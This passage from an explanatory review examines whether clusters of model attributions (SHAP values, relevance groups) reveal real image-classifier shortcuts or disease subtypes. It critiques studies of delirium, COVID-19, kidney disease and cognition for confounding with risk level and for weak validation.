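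A single component can mix several kinds of evidence, so Chormai and colleagues also developed a method to divide a layer into several groups of directions. For basketball pictures, four groups corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. For cartons, one of the four groups responded to a watermark of Chinese characters. That group's relevance scored 0.91 at distinguishing pictures with the characters from pictures without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four clusters from spectral relevance analysis scored 0.84. Chormai and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage for cues that change position, but this comparison covers only one kind of watermark in one class.

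Adding such characters to a quarter of the pictures of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent, which confirmed the shortcut. Subtracting the above-average relevance of the suspicious group from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points, and retraining the network's last layer recovered 4.8.

The groups of directions can also serve as the axes of a new attribution space. Chormai and colleagues plotted pictures of six kinds of butterfly by the relevance of three such groups. Monarchs and admirals both had high values for a pattern of white dots, while only monarchs had high values for an orange and black texture. Unlike pixels, these axes keep their meaning when the butterfly moves to another part of the picture. Some of the separation in the plot comes from the method, however, because each picture's relevance was computed for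 the score of its own species. Monarchs and admirals would be easier to compare if their coordinates explained the same output, such as the score for "monarch".

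## Patient groups found when the true groups are unknown

Some medical researchers fit a model that predicts a disease or its severity, cluster the patients by their attributions and suggest that the clusters may be subtypes of the disease. These subtypes are harder to check than a suspected shortcut in a photograph classifier, which researchers could test by editing the image. Editing a patient's record can similarly show how a risk model uses, say, blood pressure, but it can't show whether the patient has a different form of the disease.

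Schulz and colleagues could compare such clusters with known tumour subtypes. When the subtypes are unknown, other evidence is needed. Real groups should appear among patients the model was not trained on, and again in another cohort or after a refit. They should differ in outcomes the model was not trained on. They should also differ in more than predicted risk, which attributions always reflect because their sum gives the prediction.

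### Mortality and kidney disease

Lundberg and colleagues based their mortality clusters on a US health survey from the early 1970s. Their model used 79 predictors to estimate the risk of death for 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992. The published figure has one column per person and one row per predictor. Hierarchical clustering orders the columns, so people with similar attributions are side by side and groups appear as blocks of colour.

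Age has by far the largest influence on this model's predictions, followed by sex. Being a man raises the logarithm of the predicted death rate by about 0.6, as much as seven extra years of age. Other predictors have little effect on average but a large effect for a few people, such as those with very high blood protein. These rare effects almost always raise the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues attribute this to there being many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long.

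Finding a cluster of people who share a rare risk could be useful, since an average importance score hides such a cluster. But hierarchical clustering can produce any number of groups from 2 to 14,407, whether or not there are gaps between them. The picture can't show which blocks would reappear in a second survey.

In the kidney plot described earlier, the first two components followed blood creatinine and protein in the urine. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less, and protein gets into the urine when the filters leak. The plot shows more than the level of risk, because it separates patients with the same predicted risk of kidney failure if one's risk comes mainly from creatinine and the other's mainly from protein. However, it shows two kinds of risk factor, not two kinds of patient, because both components are continuous and a patient can score high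 on both.

The kidney data average 2.7 visits per patient. Lundberg and colleagues describe dividing the visits into training, validation and test sets, so a held-out visit may belong to a patient whose other visits are in the training set.

Oropeza-Valdez, Padron-Manrique and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring metabolic anomalies in COVID-19 and post-COVID-19*, had the same problem with raw predictors that Lundberg and colleagues had described. Their data covered 111 metabolites in 142 COVID-19 patients, 48 people after COVID-19 and 38 controls. Glucose and lactic acid dominated the clustering of the raw data because their values were the largest. Standardising the columns helped, but it gives irrelevant metabolites as much weight as relevant ones. They then found subgroups of patients in the SHAP values, but they looked for them after a UMAP projection and had few patients, so some of the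 subgroups could easily have arisen by chance.

### Delirium after surgery

Delirium, a sudden state of confusion, affects up to 46 per cent of surgical patients and probably has several causes. In *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026) first tried their procedure on simulated patients, then looked for subtypes of delirium in the attributions of a risk model.

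The simulation had 3,000 patients, each with 30 predictors drawn independently from a bell curve. One type of patient stayed healthy and three types became delirious, each according to its own rule. In one type, for example, predictor 13 had to be above 0.5 and predictors 10 and 14 had to be at most 0.5. The model learned only who became delirious, not which type they were. The raw data showed no separation between the types, but clustering the SHAP values correctly grouped all or nearly all patients of every type. The predictors with the largest attributions in each group largely matched those in its rule.

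Real patients are much harder to group than simulated ones. The simulation's rules determine the outcome exactly, so a flexible model can learn them almost without error. A short calculation shows that just over half of randomly drawn points satisfy none of the four rules. If the program discards these points, the simulation has no patients who fall between the types.

The real data came from 3,118 intensive care patients aged 65 or over at a Swiss university hospital. Zheng and colleagues summarised each patient's vital signs, laboratory tests, drugs and nursing assessments before, during and after the operation in 587 numbers. Their best model used boosted trees. Given one patient with delirium and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with delirium about 74 per cent of the time. That is useful but leaves much of what causes delirium unexplained.

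A t-SNE plot of the raw predictors showed no clear groups, while a plot of the SHAP values showed four well-separated ones. Zheng and colleagues chose four because that number did reasonably well on numerical measures of cluster quality and the physicians on the team supported it. The main text doesn't give the physicians' reasons. If they favoured four because the resulting groups made clinical sense, then that clinical sense is not independent evidence for the groups.

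The article describes three of the groups in detail. The fourth probably consists mostly of patients without delirium, like the healthy type in the simulation.

| Group | Prominent in the attributions | In the original measurements |
|---|---|---|
| β | Low eosinophil count (a type of white blood cell), the sedative dexmedetomidine | More delirium where the lowest scores on an agitation scale are higher |
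| γ | Breathing rate and systolic blood pressure in intensive care | More delirium where self-care scores are lower |
| δ | Dementia | Nearly all patients have dementia |

Zheng and colleagues see the dementia group as strong support for their approach, because doctors have long known that dementia makes delirium more likely. The group shows that the model learned something sensible. But any yes-or-no predictor with a large effect splits attribution space in two, so sorting the raw table by the dementia column would probably produce much the same group.

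They also repeated the clustering with data from successive stages of the hospital stay. Group γ was distinct early on, while β and δ separated only gradually. This is odd for δ, because dementia normally precedes the operation. Perhaps the hospital often records the diagnosis only later, in which case the model may be using information that a doctor wouldn't have had at the time.

The descriptions of the groups rely on the model's predictors and on the delirium diagnosis it was trained to predict. Differences in survival, length of stay or later memory loss would be stronger evidence of subtypes, because these outcomes were not in the model's training data.

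### Refitted models and other cohorts

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the groups stay the same when the model is retrained. They trained the model ten times, with different random seeds and different divisions of the patients into training and validation sets. They then clustered each model's SHAP values into four groups and matched the groups from the other nine models to those from the best one. The median share of patients who stayed in the same group was above 88 per cent.

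How impressive 88 per cent agreement is depends on the sizes of the groups. Two unrelated groupings into four equal groups agree for about 25 per cent of patients. If each puts 70 per cent of patients into one group and 10 per cent into each of the others, they agree for 52 per cent by chance. The AMI corrects for chance agreement. It would also be useful to know the agreement for each group, because a group that depends on one yes-or-no predictor will reappear in almost any refit. Still, 88 per cent is good evidence that the groups aren't an accident of one training run. But up to one patient in eight changes groups in a typical refit, which would matter if doctors chose treatments by group.

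All ten models were boosted trees trained on patients from the same hospital, and the clusters included patients from the training data. The test therefore doesn't show whether the groups would appear with a neural network or in another hospital.

Bi, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2026) used data from 2,372 people in seven cohorts in their preprint, *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry*. They trained models on the largest cohort, 845 people from Greifswald in Germany, to predict scores on a memory test and on the Stroop test, which measures how much conflicting information slows a person's reactions. For the clustering, they used models based on age, sex, body mass index, depressive symptoms and measures of sleep, and explained the predictions for the same 845 people. They found four groups for the Stroop test and six for the memory test, which differed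 mainly in age.

To look for these groups elsewhere, Bi and colleagues defined each one by a rule about ranges of the original predictors. They found two of the four Stroop groups among 191 people in Liège and one among 511 people in San Diego. They found three of the six memory groups among 48 people in Stockholm.

This is a weaker test than it sounds because Bi and colleagues kept the model and the background data fixed, so people with the same measurements must get the same attributions, whether they are in Liège or Greifswald. Finding a group again mostly means that the new cohort contains people with measurements in the right ranges, and not finding it may mean only that such people are scarce there. Bi and colleagues mention differences in age and sex between the cohorts as possible reasons for the missing groups.

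For a stronger test, an analyst could fit a separate model in a second cohort and use both models to explain their predictions for the same people. If the two sets of attributions give similar groups, as measured by the AMI, the groups don't depend on what one model learned from one cohort.

Some of the differences between the groups in how sleep contributed to the predictions may also be noise that the models fitted. In held-out people from Greifswald, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.43 for the Stroop test and 0.29 for memory, whether or not the model used sleep data. Shuffling the sleep values among the participants made no significant difference either. Bi and colleagues could check for noise by clustering the attributions of the models with shuffled sleep values. If groups with distinctive sleep contributions still appeared, they couldn't come from any relation between sleep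 and cognition.

### Groups or levels of risk?

Wong, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases Using UK Biobank*, studied 7,846 infected people. Of these, 2,386 had severe infections (hospitalization or death), and 477 died. The 97 predictors came from records made before the pandemic, so the infection can't have affected them. Wong and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict severe illness and death, then clustered the SHAP values separately for severe and fatal cases.

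Wong and colleagues found two groups of severe cases. One had higher attributions for most risk factors, including age, number of medicines and poor kidney function. By the sum rule, this group must also have had a higher predicted risk, so the split looks largely like one between high and low risk. They suggest that people in the other group may have become severely ill for reasons the data don't cover, such as their genes. That may be true, but such a group is not evidence of a subtype, because some patients fall ill despite a low predicted risk under any imperfect model.

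The fatal cases formed three groups. The first was younger and had high attributions for waist circumference. The third was the oldest, with more diabetes and other illnesses, and the second was in between. The contributions of age and waist circumference go in opposite directions, which would not happen if the groups were simply levels of risk. But age is so influential that the groups may still be close to levels of risk. Across all infected people, the average size of an attribution in the model of death was 0.708 for age and 0.035 for waist circumference. If the attributions of the ten most important predictors were uncorrelated and similarly distributed, age would account for about 98 per cent of their total variance.

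The published comparison of the groups shows only risk factors whose attributions differed significantly between them. These significance tests are weak evidence that the groups are real, because the clustering used the same attributions to make the groups as different as possible. If we split a single column of normally distributed data at its average, the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, which is highly significant even though the data contain no groups.

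It is also unclear how far the clusters reflect held-out patients. Wong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and averaged the SHAP values over the folds, so each patient's values may come partly from models trained on that patient's data. They call for replication in independent cohorts.

A plain logistic regression predicted both outcomes about as well as the boosted trees. It ranked a severe case above a milder one in 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 72 per cent for the trees, and both methods reached 81 per cent for deaths. Clustering the regression's log-odds attributions as well would be an easy way to check whether the groups depend on the thresholds in the trees.

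The most direct way to test whether attribution groups are more than levels of risk is to compare them with groups formed from the prediction alone. For example, if clustering the attributions of held-out patients gives four groups, the analyst sorts the same patients by predicted risk and cuts the list into four groups of matching sizes. If the AMI between the two groupings is close to 1, the attributions have added almost nothing beyond predicted risk.

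Even if the AMI is low, a difference in average risk may be the only reason the groups differ in other outcomes. Suppose one group has an average predicted risk of 40 per cent and an average hospital stay of 12 days, and another has an average risk of 20 per cent and an average stay of 8 days. The analyst should compare patients from the two groups whose predicted risk is about the same, say between 25 and 35 per cent. If patients from both groups stay for about 10 days, predicted risk explains the difference. If the 4-day gap remains, the groups contain information that the prediction doesn't.

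Subtracting a patient's average attribution from each entry of their vector makes the entries add up to zero, but it doesn't remove the risk level. In a model that uses only age, the remaining numbers are still larger for patients whose age contributes more, so clustering them would again group patients by level of risk.

### A difference in the model or in the disease

Under the definition in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), a local attribution depends on both the model and the input. Two clusters of attribution vectors are therefore evidence that the model reaches its predictions differently for two sets of patients. Claiming that the disease has two subtypes requires evidence that the patients differ in disease mechanism, disease course or response to treatment.

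A single disease with two ordinary risk factors can appear to have two subtypes. Suppose half the population is old and half is obese, independently. The risk of death from an infection is 1 per cent for people who are neither, and old age and obesity each add 10 percentage points.

| | Risk of death | Deaths among 10,000 infected people |
|---|---|---|
| Young, not obese | 1% | 25 |
| Young, obese | 11% | 275 |
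| Old, not obese | 11% | 275 |
| Old, obese | 21% | 525 |

Obesity adds the same risk at every age, but young people without it rarely die. Of the 300 young people who died, 92 per cent were obese, compared with 66 per cent of the 800 old people who died. Somebody who looks only at the deaths could wrongly conclude that the disease takes one form in young obese people and another in the old.

A model that works in log-odds would seem to confirm the mistake. Obesity raises the log-odds by 2.5 for young people and by only 0.8 for old people, so it gets larger attributions among the young. Wong and colleagues report this pattern for waist circumference and death, and suggest that there may be "pathophysiologically distinct subgroups" of fatal cases. A single disease could have produced their result, though the invented example doesn't show that they are wrong.

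Zheng and colleagues also use the model to make a claim about the disease when they write that each group may have its own underlying mechanism. Bi and colleagues more cautiously describe their clusters as recurring patterns in how the model makes its predictions, not as biological subtypes. Real subtypes can also be missed because they share one cluster. In the Alzheimer's data of Lin and Fukuyama, the attributions merged two genetic subgroups that were clearly visible in the raw predictors.

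### Hypotheses worth testing

The method can still be a useful source of hypotheses. A hypothesis only has to be plausible enough to be worth testing, and clustering attributions takes little extra work once a hospital has a risk model. Some follow-up studies may be wasted on false leads, but finding a real subtype could change how doctors treat thousands of patients.

The alternatives are also weak. With 587 predictors, most of them irrelevant to delirium, clustering the raw data is likely to find groups that differ in something else, or no groups. Doctors can suggest subtypes from experience, but these tend to be combinations they already know. Attributions concentrate on what matters for the outcome, and in the experiments with planted groups they recovered divisions that the training labels did not contain.

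Zheng and colleagues point out that patients with the same risk may need different treatments. A risk score can't help a doctor choose between those treatments, but attributions at least suggest what to investigate. Two kidney patients may have equal risk, one because of poor filtering and the other because of leaking protein, and doctors already take that difference seriously. Lundberg and colleagues' model found it without being given any information about which measurements belonged together, and there is no reason to think that all such differences are already known.

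The groups are also described by ordinary measurements, which makes them easy to test. If low eosinophil counts mark a form of delirium that involves the immune system, then other inflammation markers, which the model never used, should differ between patients in group β and equally high-risk patients outside it. A hospital could check this with stored blood samples and would probably find out quickly if the idea is wrong.

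The attributions for group β suggest that dexmedetomidine is associated with less delirium, but doctors chose who got the drug, perhaps partly based on how agitated the patients were. The drug is also one of the model's predictors, so receiving it helps determine which group a patient belongs to. To test the drug in a trial, researchers would first have to refit the model without it, using only measurements available before treatment, and assign new patients to the resulting groups. They could then give the drug to a random half of each group and see whether its benefit differs between groups by more than the patients' predicted risk would explain.
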